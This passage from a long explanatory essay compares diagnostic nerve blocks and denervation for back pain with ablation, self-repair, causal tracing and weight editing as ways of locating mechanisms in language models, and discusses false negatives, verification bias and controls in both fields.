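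Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested their method of selecting units by randomly labelling half of a set of grammatical sentences "ungrammatical" and searching for units again. The units found in two halves of these mislabelled data overlapped by 1.03 per cent, compared with 63 to 95 per cent for the real phenomena. The method therefore doesn't simply pick the same unusual units every time.

Held-out prompts can't correct for how researchers rank the parts. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tests neurons linked to Chinese and English on held-out sentences. When the researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but the result for English neurons was unreliable. When they ranked neurons by activity, ablating each language's neurons hurt that language more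 than the other in only seven of nine models.

### Errors that random controls miss

A random control can't show that a circuit serves only one task. In the invented table of tasks and ablations, ablating the addition circuit lowered scores by 60 points on addition and 45 on science questions. If ablating a matched random set lowers each score by 5 points, the circuit passes the control for both tasks. Most of Li and Subramani's component circuits had clearly positive necessity but weren't selective.

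The language units have this problem too. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its prompts, so it fails at any task given in words. Comparing them with random units can't show whether they handle grammar or whether the model needs them to read anything at all.

Random ablation is roughly the network equivalent of a saline injection, since it measures the effect of intervening without hitting the suspected target. The equivalent of blocking a neighbouring nerve is ablating another task's circuit and checking whether the network can still perform the first task. Neither control shows whether a head is a source or a relay, because ablating a head that only copies the answer can do far more damage than ablating random heads.

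## When the right part is switched off and nothing changes

A negative result can also be wrong. The pain or behaviour may persist even though the intervention targeted the nerve or attention head responsible for it. In the clinic, one common reason is that the anaesthetic never silenced the nerve. Overwriting an activation can't fail that way, but later parts of the network may make up for what the researcher removed.

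### Testing the block on a joint with a known pain

To find out how often a block misses a real cause, researchers need people whose source of pain is certain. Kaplan, Dreyfuss and colleagues (1998), in *The ability of lumbar medial branch blocks to anesthetize the zygapophysial joint*, caused the pain themselves. They injected contrast medium into one of the two lowest facet joints of 18 volunteers without back pain until the stretched joint capsule hurt. A week later, 15 of the volunteers received medial branch injections for the same joint, either 2 per cent lidocaine or saline, without knowing which. Half an hour after the injections, the researchers stretched the joint again in the 14 volunteers whose injections had avoided the veins.

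All five volunteers who had received saline felt pain, but only one of the nine who had received lidocaine did. If lidocaine had no effect, chance would produce a split this clear about 3 times in 1,000. The block can therefore stop pain from a facet joint, which physicians had assumed but not shown. One failure in nine is 11 per cent, but with so few people the true failure rate could be anything from below 1 per cent to 48 per cent. The experiment also left out the volunteer whose injection entered a vein, so it shows the block at its best.

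### Anaesthetic carried off in a vein

Blood vessels often run beside the medial branch, and anaesthetic injected into one does little to numb the nerve. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2008), in *Intravascular injection in lumbar medial branch block*, watched contrast medium on live X-ray during 1,433 blocks and saw it enter a vessel in 88 of them (6.1 per cent). Pulling back the plunger to look for blood, a quicker check, detected only 30 of the 88, and a still X-ray detected only 52.

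Lee and colleagues found no link between uptake and the physician's experience, the needle's thickness or the patient's age. But *Incidence of intravascular uptake in lumbar spinal injection procedures*, which covers 1,219 injections of several kinds, reports that uptake was twice as likely in patients over 50. It gives the same rate, 6.1 per cent, for facet joint injections, and 10.8 per cent for injections through the foramen, a route physicians also use for selective nerve root blocks.

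Even live X-ray misses some uptake of contrast into blood vessels. In *Detection of Intravascular Injection During Lumbar Medial Branch Blocks* (2016), Kennedy, Mattie and colleagues saw uptake on live X-ray in 38 of 344 blocks (11 per cent) and moved the needle each time until the uptake stopped. They then injected contrast again using digital subtraction, in which a computer removes the bones from the picture and leaves only the moving contrast. This revealed uptake in another 27 blocks (7.8 per cent).

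The risk is higher for a whole joint, because the physician has to numb two nerves. If each injection has a 7.8 per cent chance of undetected uptake, and the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one injection enters a vessel is

$$1 - (1 - 0.078)^2 \approx 0.15$$

Fewer than 15 per cent of blocks would actually fail for this reason, since a vessel may carry off only some of the drug.

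### Missed nerves and unusual anatomy

The needle may also be in the wrong place. *Ultrasound-guided lumbar medial branch blocks and intra-articular facet joint injections* pools seven studies in which physicians placed the needle by ultrasound and then checked it on X-ray. About 11 per cent of the placements were wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 17). The results varied widely between studies, but were more consistent in those that also used contrast medium, where 7 per cent of placements were wrong.

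A physician can place the needle precisely but at the wrong level of the spine. Van Oosterwyck and colleagues cite an analysis in which 9.9 per cent of people had a transitional vertebra, one with features of both the lower back and the sacrum, the bone below it. Radiologists' reports had missed about 70 per cent of these. A physician who counts from the wrong vertebra could numb the nerves of a neighbouring joint and wrongly rule out the painful one.

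Some joints may also have an extra nerve supply. Van Oosterwyck and colleagues describe research in rats in which nerve fibres from one low facet joint led to dorsal root ganglia at five levels of the spine and to ganglia of the sympathetic chain. If human joints have similar connections, some pain signals could bypass both numbed branches. In Kaplan's experiment, eight of nine volunteers felt no pain, which suggests that such connections seldom matter much, although one may explain why the ninth volunteer still felt pain.

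### More than one source of pain

When two joints hurt independently (the OR case described earlier), numbing one leaves the pain from the other. *Predictability of the effects of facet joint infiltration* notes that patients with chronic back pain usually have changes at several levels of the spine. Not every worn joint hurts, but a patient may have more than one that does.

Suppose two facet joints cause a patient's pain, which is 7 out of 10, and numbing one of them reduces it to 4. The 43 per cent relief counts as a negative result even by the lenient 50 per cent standard, although that joint causes almost half of the pain. Numbing both joints in one session could show that facet joints are responsible, but not how much each contributes.

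Cohen, Bhaskar and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus practice guidelines on interventions for lumbar facet joint pain*, conclude that stricter criteria for a positive block are likely to improve the results of denervation but also to produce more false negatives. They suggest that some clinical trials may need stricter criteria than ordinary practice. Excluding a patient who might have benefited is more acceptable in a trial than in a clinic, where that patient may lose a useful treatment.

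### Numb skin after a negative block

If a nerve supplies skin, the numbness test described earlier matters most when the pain persists after the block. If the skin feels normal, the physician should repeat the block before drawing any conclusion. If the skin is numb, the block worked, and the pain must have another source or reach the brain by another route. *Multidisciplinary strategies to treat painful mononeuropathies in the upper extremity* advises that surgery on the nerve may be less effective in that case.

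A negative medial branch block is harder to interpret because the physician has no area of skin to test for numbness. Stretching the joint, as Kaplan and colleagues did, would show directly whether the block had numbed it, but this requires another needle in the joint and would hurt if the block had failed.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

A network's behaviour can survive even when the part that normally produces it is certainly off. The best-known example is name completion in GPT-2 small, where the model must choose which of two names ends a sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang and colleagues identified three "name-mover" heads that copy the right name to the output.

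According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating all three name movers lowers the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues called backup name movers, raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the backups along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, but the general name is now self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to the rescaling step before the output, which enlarges whatever remains when an ablation shrinks the total. They traced another part to a few neurons that normally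 counteract an earlier head's output and do so less once that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this lack of change has a single explanation. In their account, later parts already respond to the signal in the intact model, most of them by counteracting it, and ablation removes the signal they were counteracting. Nothing switches on in response to the damage. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only the states before and after, and a part that switches on can look identical in both to one that responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

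### A signed dose

Researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The score was the average logit of the right answer words minus the average logit of the wrong ones. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two neurons, the "core", with their values on the partner statement removed 53 to 57 per cent of the model's total score.

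To set the core at intermediate strengths, they defined a dose λ. If the core neuron has the value $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, then

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x), \qquad a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = −1 it has the counterfactual value, taken from the partner statement. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint of the two, which carries no information about which statement the model is reading.

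For example, if the neuron is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, its value on the true statement is 5 + λ. Overwriting it with its mean of 5 is a dose of 0, but a researcher who overwrites it with zero unknowingly applies a dose of −5, far beyond the full counterfactual.

### Measuring a later neuron at each dose

The next step is to measure what a later neuron does while the core is at a given dose. Ahmad and colleagues call this a nested intervention:

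1. Set the core to dose λ on the statement and record the score.
2. Set the core to the same dose on the partner statement and save the later neuron's activation. In the example, a dose of 0.5 makes the core 5.5 on the true statement and 4.5 on the false one.
3. Return to the original statement, keep the core at dose λ, overwrite the later neuron with the saved activation and record the score again.
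4. Subtract the second score from the first.

The result, $E(\lambda)$, is the later neuron's contribution. If overwriting the neuron raises the score from 5 to 6, then $E$ is −1, so the neuron had been lowering the score for the right answer. Both scores come from runs with the core at the same dose, so the damage from the dose itself cancels out.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

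$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the neuron's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. A neuron with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay because it passes the core's signal on.

Take an invented neuron with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5:

| Dose λ | Core | Contribution of the later neuron |
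|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal value | −1.0 |
| +0.5 | Halfway to the midpoint | −0.25 |
| 0 | Midpoint | +0.5 |
| −1 | Value from the partner | +2.0 |

The same rule, with the same two numbers, describes the neuron throughout. A researcher who compared only the normal run with a run at the midpoint would see the neuron go from opposing the right answer to supporting it, which would look like a rescue. The dose of +0.5 helps distinguish the two explanations because a neuron that switched on only when the core's signal disappeared would still contribute −1.0 at that dose, not −0.25.

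### Sixty-eight of 81 directions

Ahmad and colleagues tested directions whose weights raise or lower the logits of words related to truth and falsity. Most were single neurons, and the rest came from attention heads or from a decomposition of the weights. Eighty-one of them came later in the network than the core, so the core could influence them. Of these, 68 had a slope that reliably differed from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. Of the other 13, seven had no detectable slope and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for neurons in general, since the researchers chose the directions by the words they affect.

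At the midpoint, many counterweights still work against the right answer, but less than in the normal run, which makes the ablation look less damaging. For example, one neuron in Mistral 7B has an own value of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. It lowers the score by 0.79 in the normal run, by 0.39 at the midpoint, and by almost nothing at λ = −1.

To test the lines, the researchers fitted them at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical prediction was off by 9 per cent of the direction's range. Depending on the model, the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation in the new measurements. Beyond −1 the response levelled off and the lines no longer fitted.

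Directions whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output also tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the idea that the connection exists in the weights before anyone intervenes. However, the alignment predicted a direction's ordinary contribution about as well as it predicted the slope, and it doesn't show whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay.

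### The backup heads again

GPT-2 small is the most useful test for the history of self-repair, because other researchers had already chosen the task and labelled the heads. Ahmad and colleagues used two of the name movers as the core and measured the ten later heads in the published circuit. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were backup name movers.

The steepest slope, −0.89, was for a copy-suppression head, which lowers the logit of whatever word the model is about to predict. The next steepest was −0.13. Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The last head's response was curved, apparently because it received the core's signal mainly through the copy-suppression head. When the researchers controlled that head as well, the curve became nearly straight.

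### Whether the law settles what self-repair is

These results count strongly against the idea that self-repair is always an emergency response. Heads that seemed to step in after an ablation were already responding to the name movers in the intact model. The straight line matters less, because almost any smooth response looks straight over a short enough range. Ahmad and colleagues found that drawing a line between the measurements on either side of a missing dose predicted the response at that dose better than their law did, so the true response is slightly curved. For most of these directions, the intermediate doses rule out a large jump at some threshold.

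A head can look dormant in the normal run and still follow the line. With own = 1.5 and γ = −1.5, for example, it contributes nothing in the normal run and 1.5 at the midpoint. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backup heads as dormant, but this need not contradict the account here. The same paper found that the backups' response grew as more name movers were removed, as a proportional response would. If a head really switched on, its contribution would stay flat at small doses and rise only at larger ones. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such heads may exist.

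The evidence does not support a single explanation for self-repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided self-repair into three parts on the same kind of name task. They ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the loss. Copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing less, other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, and the rescaling step supplied the remaining 0.14 or so.

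The weaker suppression is what Ahmad and colleagues describe. The contribution of the other heads may also fit their description, but Gupta and colleagues removed whole heads instead of varying the dose, so their data can't show whether it does. Rescaling is a separate mechanism, although Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked on the true-or-false task. Rushing and Nanda may therefore be right that self-repair has several mechanisms, even if most of them respond in proportion to the loss. Ahmad and colleagues tested only two tasks, each with a one-word answer, and nobody knows whether the law holds when a model writes at length.

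### Why compensation is not spread

Spread leads people to blame the wrong part, such as a healthy facet joint when the pain comes from a cluneal nerve, while compensation leads them to overlook a real cause. When later heads compensate for an ablated name mover, the model still answers correctly, and the researcher concludes that the name mover doesn't matter.

Researchers usually deal with spread by making the intervention smaller, but to overcome compensation they usually have to intervene on more parts, which raises the risk of removing functions unrelated to the behaviour. A larger ablation therefore needs the matched random controls described earlier even more than a small one does.

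### Finding a cause that compensation hides

The most direct response is to ablate the suspected part together with its possible backups. Testing every combination is impractical, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks the candidates. It ablates each remaining head once with the name movers intact and once with them removed, and looks for heads whose effect is larger the second time. On the earlier scale, where guessing scores 0.5, this method scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, while ablating heads one at a time in the intact model scored 0.603. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, gave a score of only about 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads first.

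If compensation has hidden the relevant heads from ablation, researchers can often find them by calculating how much each head's output adds directly to the score. This is possible because the final vector is a sum of the components' outputs. The calculation requires no ablation, so self-repair can't affect it. It works less well for early heads, whose influence passes mostly through other components.

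Graded doses help explain a weak result. If a later head's contribution changes steadily as the dose falls from +1 to 0, the head was probably offsetting the signal all along. If it changes only near 0, the head may be switching on. Five doses between +1 and −1 are enough for a first look, but the method needs matched pairs of prompts.

A researcher can also prevent the compensation by holding later heads at the outputs they had in the normal run. Gupta and colleagues did this in six Pythia models, a family trained on the same data at different sizes. They removed about the same direct contribution to the right name from each and measured the fall in the logit difference. Three of the models show the range of results:

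| Model size | Contribution removed | Fall with later heads free | Fall with later heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the ordinary ablation slightly improved the score, so a researcher who looked only at the output might think the ablated heads were harmful. Holding the later heads fixed revealed almost all of the loss. In the largest model, about two thirds of the loss was visible without this step. If the pattern holds for other tasks, false negatives from self-repair are a greater danger in the small models that researchers often study than in larger ones.

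Holding the later heads' outputs fixed can also exaggerate a loss. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the score fell by twice the contribution removed, perhaps because the fixed outputs no longer matched the rest of the computation. The fall with later heads free measures how well the model performs without the ablated heads. Holding the later heads fixed gives a rougher estimate of what the ablated heads contribute in the intact model.

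## Checking a localisation against surgery, denervation and model editing

Repeating a block or an ablation can produce the same error again, so clinicians and researchers also need evidence that doesn't depend on the method used for the localisation.

A second diagnostic method rarely settles whether a localisation is correct, because its own accuracy is also unknown. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain*, describe a study of 40 patients in which physicians numbed the L2 nerve root and later tested the discs by stimulation. The two results agreed in 46.5 per cent of cases. If both tests are meant to identify disc pain, one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so at least one has an error rate above 26 per cent, but the comparison can't show which. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, describe the same problem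 in network research, where scoring one localisation method against the parts that another method picked measures only how well the two agree.

Both fields therefore check a localisation by making a lasting change. Surgeons take pressure off a nerve root, pain physicians destroy a medial branch, and researchers edit a model's weights. If the localisation is right, a change at that place should work. This test can mislead, because a change can fail even when the localisation is right, or work when it is wrong.

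### Nerve root blocks and the results of surgery

In their 2019 review, Beynon and colleagues found six studies of selective nerve root blocks, with a total of 341 patients. North's and Yeom's groups ran two of them, the experiments with control injections. The other four followed patients whose symptoms and scans left doubt about the diagnosis, and compared the results of the block with what happened during or after surgery. The reviewers judged all six studies to be at high risk of bias.

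Three of the four studies judged the block against the outcome of surgery. In their pooled results, the block had a sensitivity of 90.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 83.1 to 95.3) and a specificity of 22.0 per cent (7.4 to 49.9). At face value, nearly four in five patients whom surgery didn't help had a positive block beforehand.

| Study | Positive block, surgery worked | Positive block, surgery failed | Negative block, surgery worked | Negative block, surgery failed |
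|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasso and colleagues, 2005 | 71 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Dooley and colleagues, 1988 | 28 | 19 | 4 | 2 |
| Williams and Germon, 2015 | 41 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 140 | 33 | 14 | 9 |

The last column shows the true negatives. There are nine here and one more in the fourth study, so the specificity of a widely used test is estimated from ten patients.

### Operating mainly after a positive block

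Of the 196 patients in the table, 173 had a positive block. Surgeons knew the results and seldom operated after a negative one, so patients with a negative block rarely had a surgical outcome to count. This is verification bias, in which the test result determines who gets checked.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. In it, 200 patients receive a block with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent, and half of them have pain from the suspected root. Surgeons operate on everyone with a positive block and on one in ten of the rest. Surgery works if the root is the source of the pain and fails otherwise.

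| | Root is the source | Root is not the source |
|---|---|---|
| Positive block, operation | 90 | 30 |
| Negative block, operation | 1 | 7 |
| Negative block, no operation | 9 | 63 |

A researcher who counts only the operated patients finds a sensitivity of 90/91, or 99 per cent, and a specificity of 7/37, or 19 per cent. The block hasn't changed, but most of its correct negative results have dropped out of the sum. If surgeons operate on all the positives and on a fraction $f$ of the negatives, then

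$$\text{apparent specificity} = \frac{f \times \text{specificity}}{f \times \text{specificity} + (1 - \text{specificity})}$$

A researcher who knows $f$ can correct the distortion by dividing the counts in the negative row by $f$. If the surgeons in the three real studies operated on one in five patients with a negative block, the 9 true negatives stand for 45 and the 14 false negatives for 70, which gives a specificity of 58 per cent and a sensitivity of 67 per cent. The one in five is a guess, and the correction also assumes that the negative patients who had surgery resemble those who didn't. Beynon and colleagues think they don't, because surgeons probably chose patients whose negative result they distrusted.

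Comparing patients within each row avoids part of the problem. Surgery worked for 140 of the 173 patients with a positive block (81 per cent) and for 14 of the 23 with a negative one (61 per cent). If surgeons did pick the most promising of the negatives, the true gap is wider. Kim and colleagues cite a later study by Yue and colleagues with similar results, in which 91 per cent of patients had good outcomes after a positive block and 60 per cent after a negative one. So the block seems to help somewhat to predict who will benefit, though a patient with a negative result may still do well.

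### When surgery fails at the right root

Another reason to distrust the 22 per cent, besides verification bias, is that a failed operation counts as a false positive even when the block was right. If a block correctly identified the painful root in 100 patients and surgery failed in 15 of them, the researcher would record 15 false positives and no true negatives, giving a specificity of zero even though the block had made no mistakes.

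Something like this may have happened in the study by Dooley and colleagues. Surgeons found a diseased root in 46 of the 47 patients with a positive block, yet the operation failed in 19 of the 47. Many of the patients had already had back surgery, and pain that persisted after one operation may well persist after another. The surgeons' findings are also weak evidence, because the surgeons expected to see disease at that root, and a root can look diseased without causing pain.

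An ideal accuracy study would operate on every patient, including those with a negative block, but Beynon and colleagues think this is unlikely to be acceptable. They propose randomising patients with an uncertain diagnosis to have the block or not, then comparing the two groups' outcomes. Such a trial doesn't need to establish where anyone's pain came from. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised trial of 99 patients having keyhole disc surgery, in which 89.6 per cent of those diagnosed with a block just beforehand had a good or excellent result, compared with 68.6 per cent of the others. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small trial of one operation.

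### Denervation after no block, one block or two

A randomised trial has already avoided verification bias for the medial branch block. Assavanop and Bhatia (2024), in *Evidence for Diagnostic Blocks Prior to Radiofrequency Ablation*, review the trial, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2010. One group of patients went straight to denervation. The second group first had to get at least 50 per cent relief from one block, and the third from each of two blocks. Treatment counted as successful if the patient had at least 50 per cent relief three months later and also felt better overall.

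| Blocks required | Patients | Denervated | Successes among the denervated | Successes in the whole group | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 51 | 17 (33 per cent) | 17 (33 per cent) | $6,286 |
| One | 49 | 18 | 7 (39 per cent) | 8 (16 per cent) | $17,142 |
| Two | 49 | 14 | 9 (64 per cent) | 11 (22 per cent) | $15,241 |

Two blocks nearly doubled the success rate among treated patients, but they also excluded some people whom denervation would have helped. Because patients were assigned at random, the group that had no block shows roughly what would have happened to the others without testing. At that group's success rate of a third, denervation would have succeeded in about 16 of 49 patients and failed in 33. After two blocks, it succeeded in 9 and failed in 5, so the blocks prevented about 28 useless procedures but denied about 7 patients a good result. As a test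 of who will respond to denervation, the pair of blocks had a sensitivity of about 55 per cent and a specificity of about 85 per cent.

The same calculation for a single block gives 43 and 66 per cent. These estimates are rough, because adding a second requirement can't increase the number of responders who qualify, so the lower sensitivity for one block must reflect chance differences between small groups.

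Cohen and colleagues asked whether physicians should do the blocks at all. Bogduk has argued that leaving out the second block may be unethical, because many patients would then undergo denervations that are bound to fail. The dispute is partly about values, since a trial organiser wants few failures among the treated, while a patient with no other option may accept a one-in-three chance of success. It also depends on whether the heat caused the 17 successes in the first group. None of the three groups had a sham procedure, so some of these patients may have improved through expectation or with time.

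Denervating mostly patients with positive blocks brings back the old bias. In a 2013 study of 61 patients, also by Cohen and colleagues, denervation succeeded in 58 per cent of those with at least 50 per cent relief from the block and in 17 per cent of the rest. The second group was so small that chance could explain the gap (P = 0.19). The cut-off that best separated successes from failures had a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 18 per cent, which is as lopsided as the figures for root blocks. Raising the required relief above 50 per cent did not significantly change the results.

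### The 2018 placebo-controlled trial

The Facet Treatment Study of 2018, by Cohen and colleagues, tested whether anaesthetic blocks predict the result of denervation better than saline injections do. If a positive block reflected only a patient's readiness to report relief, a positive saline injection would predict the result just as well. Patients received anaesthetic at the medial branches, anaesthetic in the joint, or saline, and later had denervation. According to Kim and colleagues, both kinds of anaesthetic injection predicted the outcome significantly better than saline did. This is the best evidence that the drug itself adds information, but it doesn't show that the pain came from the facet joint, because anaesthetic that spread to a neighbouring nerve within reach of the heat would also predict success.

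*Chronic Low Back Pain*, a review, reports that medial branch blocks with anaesthetic or steroid were no better than saline as a treatment over six months in the same trial. A block can be useful as a test even if it has no lasting effect.

### Whether denervation works

All these comparisons assume that destroying the right nerve relieves the pain. In *Commonly used interventional procedures for non-cancer chronic spine pain* (BMJ, February 2025), a panel rejected that assumption for ordinary practice and strongly recommended against joint denervation for chronic back or neck pain. Arnold (2026) explains to family doctors in *Interventions for Noncancer Chronic Spine Pain* that the reason is that denervation does not appear to relieve this kind of pain better than a sham procedure.

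Thirty-four medical societies asked the journal to retract the guideline, according to AusDoc's *34 medical groups demand BMJ retract ‘irresponsible’ and ‘misleading’ guideline*. Their main objections, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology societies demand retraction of 'flawed' interventional guideline*, were that the panel had combined different conditions, spinal regions and procedures, and had relied partly on techniques that physicians have abandoned. Retraction Watch's *Medical societies call for BMJ to retract ‘misleading and irresponsible’ guideline* (2025) points out that the societies represent clinicians who perform or prescribe these procedures, which is a reason to examine their objections carefully but does not refute them.

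The objection about mixing patients could matter a great deal. Suppose denervation relieves 60 per cent of patients who have facet joint pain and 20 per cent of those who don't, while a sham procedure relieves 20 per cent of all patients. In a trial where everyone has facet joint pain, denervation beats the sham by 40 percentage points. If only 30 per cent have it, the difference shrinks to 12 points, which a trial with 50 patients in each group would probably miss.

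*Unique aspects of clinical trials of invasive therapies for chronic pain* notes that in every high-quality trial of denervation, the sham group also received local anaesthetic, to hide which patients had received the heat treatment. If one dose of anaesthetic could relieve pain for months, these trials would understate the benefit of denervation. The 2018 result is evidence against such lasting relief, because anaesthetic did no better than saline.

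Other guidance is less negative. The *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* of January 2026 conditionally suggests denervation for selected patients after at least one block with 50 per cent relief, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. In *A pragmatic randomized prospective trial of cooled radiofrequency ablation*, physicians screened 1,128 patients and found 32 who qualified. The requirements included two positive blocks at 80 per cent relief. Of the 20 patients who had denervation, 70 per cent had responded at three months and 45 per cent at twelve, compared with 25 and 17 per cent of those given steroid injections into the joint. The trial had no sham group, so it can't resolve the disagreement with the BMJ panel.

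The argument is hard to settle because physicians judge the block by the results of denervation and choose patients for trials of denervation by the results of the block. A trial could avoid this circularity by randomising both patients with positive blocks and patients with negative blocks to real or sham denervation. If the real procedure beat the sham only in patients with positive blocks, that would support both the test and the treatment. If it beat the sham equally in both groups, the treatment would work but the test would be useless for choosing patients.

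### A positive block and a failed treatment

If the anaesthetic spreads, a block can relieve pain by numbing a nerve other than the one the physician aimed at. Destroying the targeted nerve then fails to stop the pain, which can look like bad luck. In the earlier example of cluneal nerve pain, the anaesthetic numbed the lateral branch, but the heat destroys only the targeted nerve, so the pain continues.

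A failed denervation doesn't prove that this happened, because several other faults have the same result:

| Cause | What happened | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The anaesthetic numbed a nerve that the heat didn't reach | Block that nerve separately |
| Expectation | The patient reported relief that didn't depend on the drug | Repeat the block with a saline control |
| Missed nerve | The heat left the medial branch working | Test the electrical activity of the multifidus, which the same nerve supplies |
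| Regrowth | The treatment worked, but the nerve grew back | Ask whether relief came first and faded over months |

Technique probably accounts for many of the missed nerves. Kim and colleagues cite a systematic review by Schneider and colleagues, which found that thicker needles placed parallel to the nerve worked better than thinner ones pointed at it. Heat spreads mostly sideways from the needle, so a parallel needle destroys a longer stretch of nerve.

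The overall failure rate can't separate these causes. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with positive blocks, 70 have facet joint pain, 20 have lateral branch pain that eased because the anaesthetic spread, and 10 felt relief because they expected it. If denervation works in 80 per cent of the first group and in nobody else, 44 patients fail. The treatment accounts for 14 of these failures and the diagnosis for 30, but all 44 patients have the same history of a positive block and continuing pain.

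### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Neural network researchers had a version of this test by 2022. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers where a model seemed to store facts, then built an editing method, ROME, that rewrites weights in the MLP of one of those layers. The edits worked, and many people took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the inference one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already knew. For each fact they measured how much of the right answer came back when they restored the activations around a given layer. They then used ROME at that layer to insert a false answer, such as placing a university in Madrid in Sweden, and scored the edit as

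$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised it as far as possible.

Tracing effects barely predicted rewrite scores, although the two should rise together if editing works best where the fact is stored. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

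These numbers are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7 per cent may reflect ROME's failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

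Later results are more mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three differently worded prompts and found peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. Three prompts about one landmark are weak evidence, but a method that edits a single layer needs more consistent localisation than this.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words in any order. In both kinds, tracing pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. In the masked models, edits also worked best at that token and much worse at tokens after the name, so tracing helped to choose which token to edit. The best layers to edit overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits at different ones.

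### Edits that work at random places

Hase and colleagues showed that a good localisation may not predict a good edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) showed that inferring a good localisation from a successful edit may also be a mistake. They used simple classifiers to pick, from the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, the 16 whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the model more truthful. Doing the same to 16 random heads usually had little effect, and the difference was far too large to be chance.

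After the result passed a random control, Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The trained edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as retraining the output weights of every attention layer, but trained edits at 16 random heads often did too. They then tried 24 single heads picked at random. For 5 of them, editing that head alone was enough, though none of the 5 had scored well with the classifiers.

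The first comparison was misleading because the classifiers and the fixed vector used the same activations, so heads that the classifiers rated poorly also received poorly aimed edits. Once the aim was corrected, the chosen heads had almost no advantage, apart from slightly better scores on multiple-choice questions. The experiment doesn't show that ablation would have failed in the same way, since Wang and Veitch never tested what the model lost without these heads.

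### Facts planted in known weights

The most direct way to test a localisation method is to create the cause at a known location first. Kaplan and colleagues tested the medial branch block this way by causing pain in a known facet joint in healthy volunteers. Boglioni and colleagues did the same for language models by controlling where training could store a fact.

The researchers took existing details of 1,200 synthetic people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and split them into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the model's eligible weights. When the model trained on a person's details, only the weights assigned to that person's group could change. Training on ordinary text changed all the weights, which preserved the model's general ability. The model was later meant to forget the details in three of the groups and keep those in the other three.

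Boglioni and colleagues then applied three methods for removing knowledge and checked which weights each had altered. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set was altered more than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best of the three methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model, although it had stopped the model from giving most of the addresses. A simple method that was given the right weights in advance scored 0.915.

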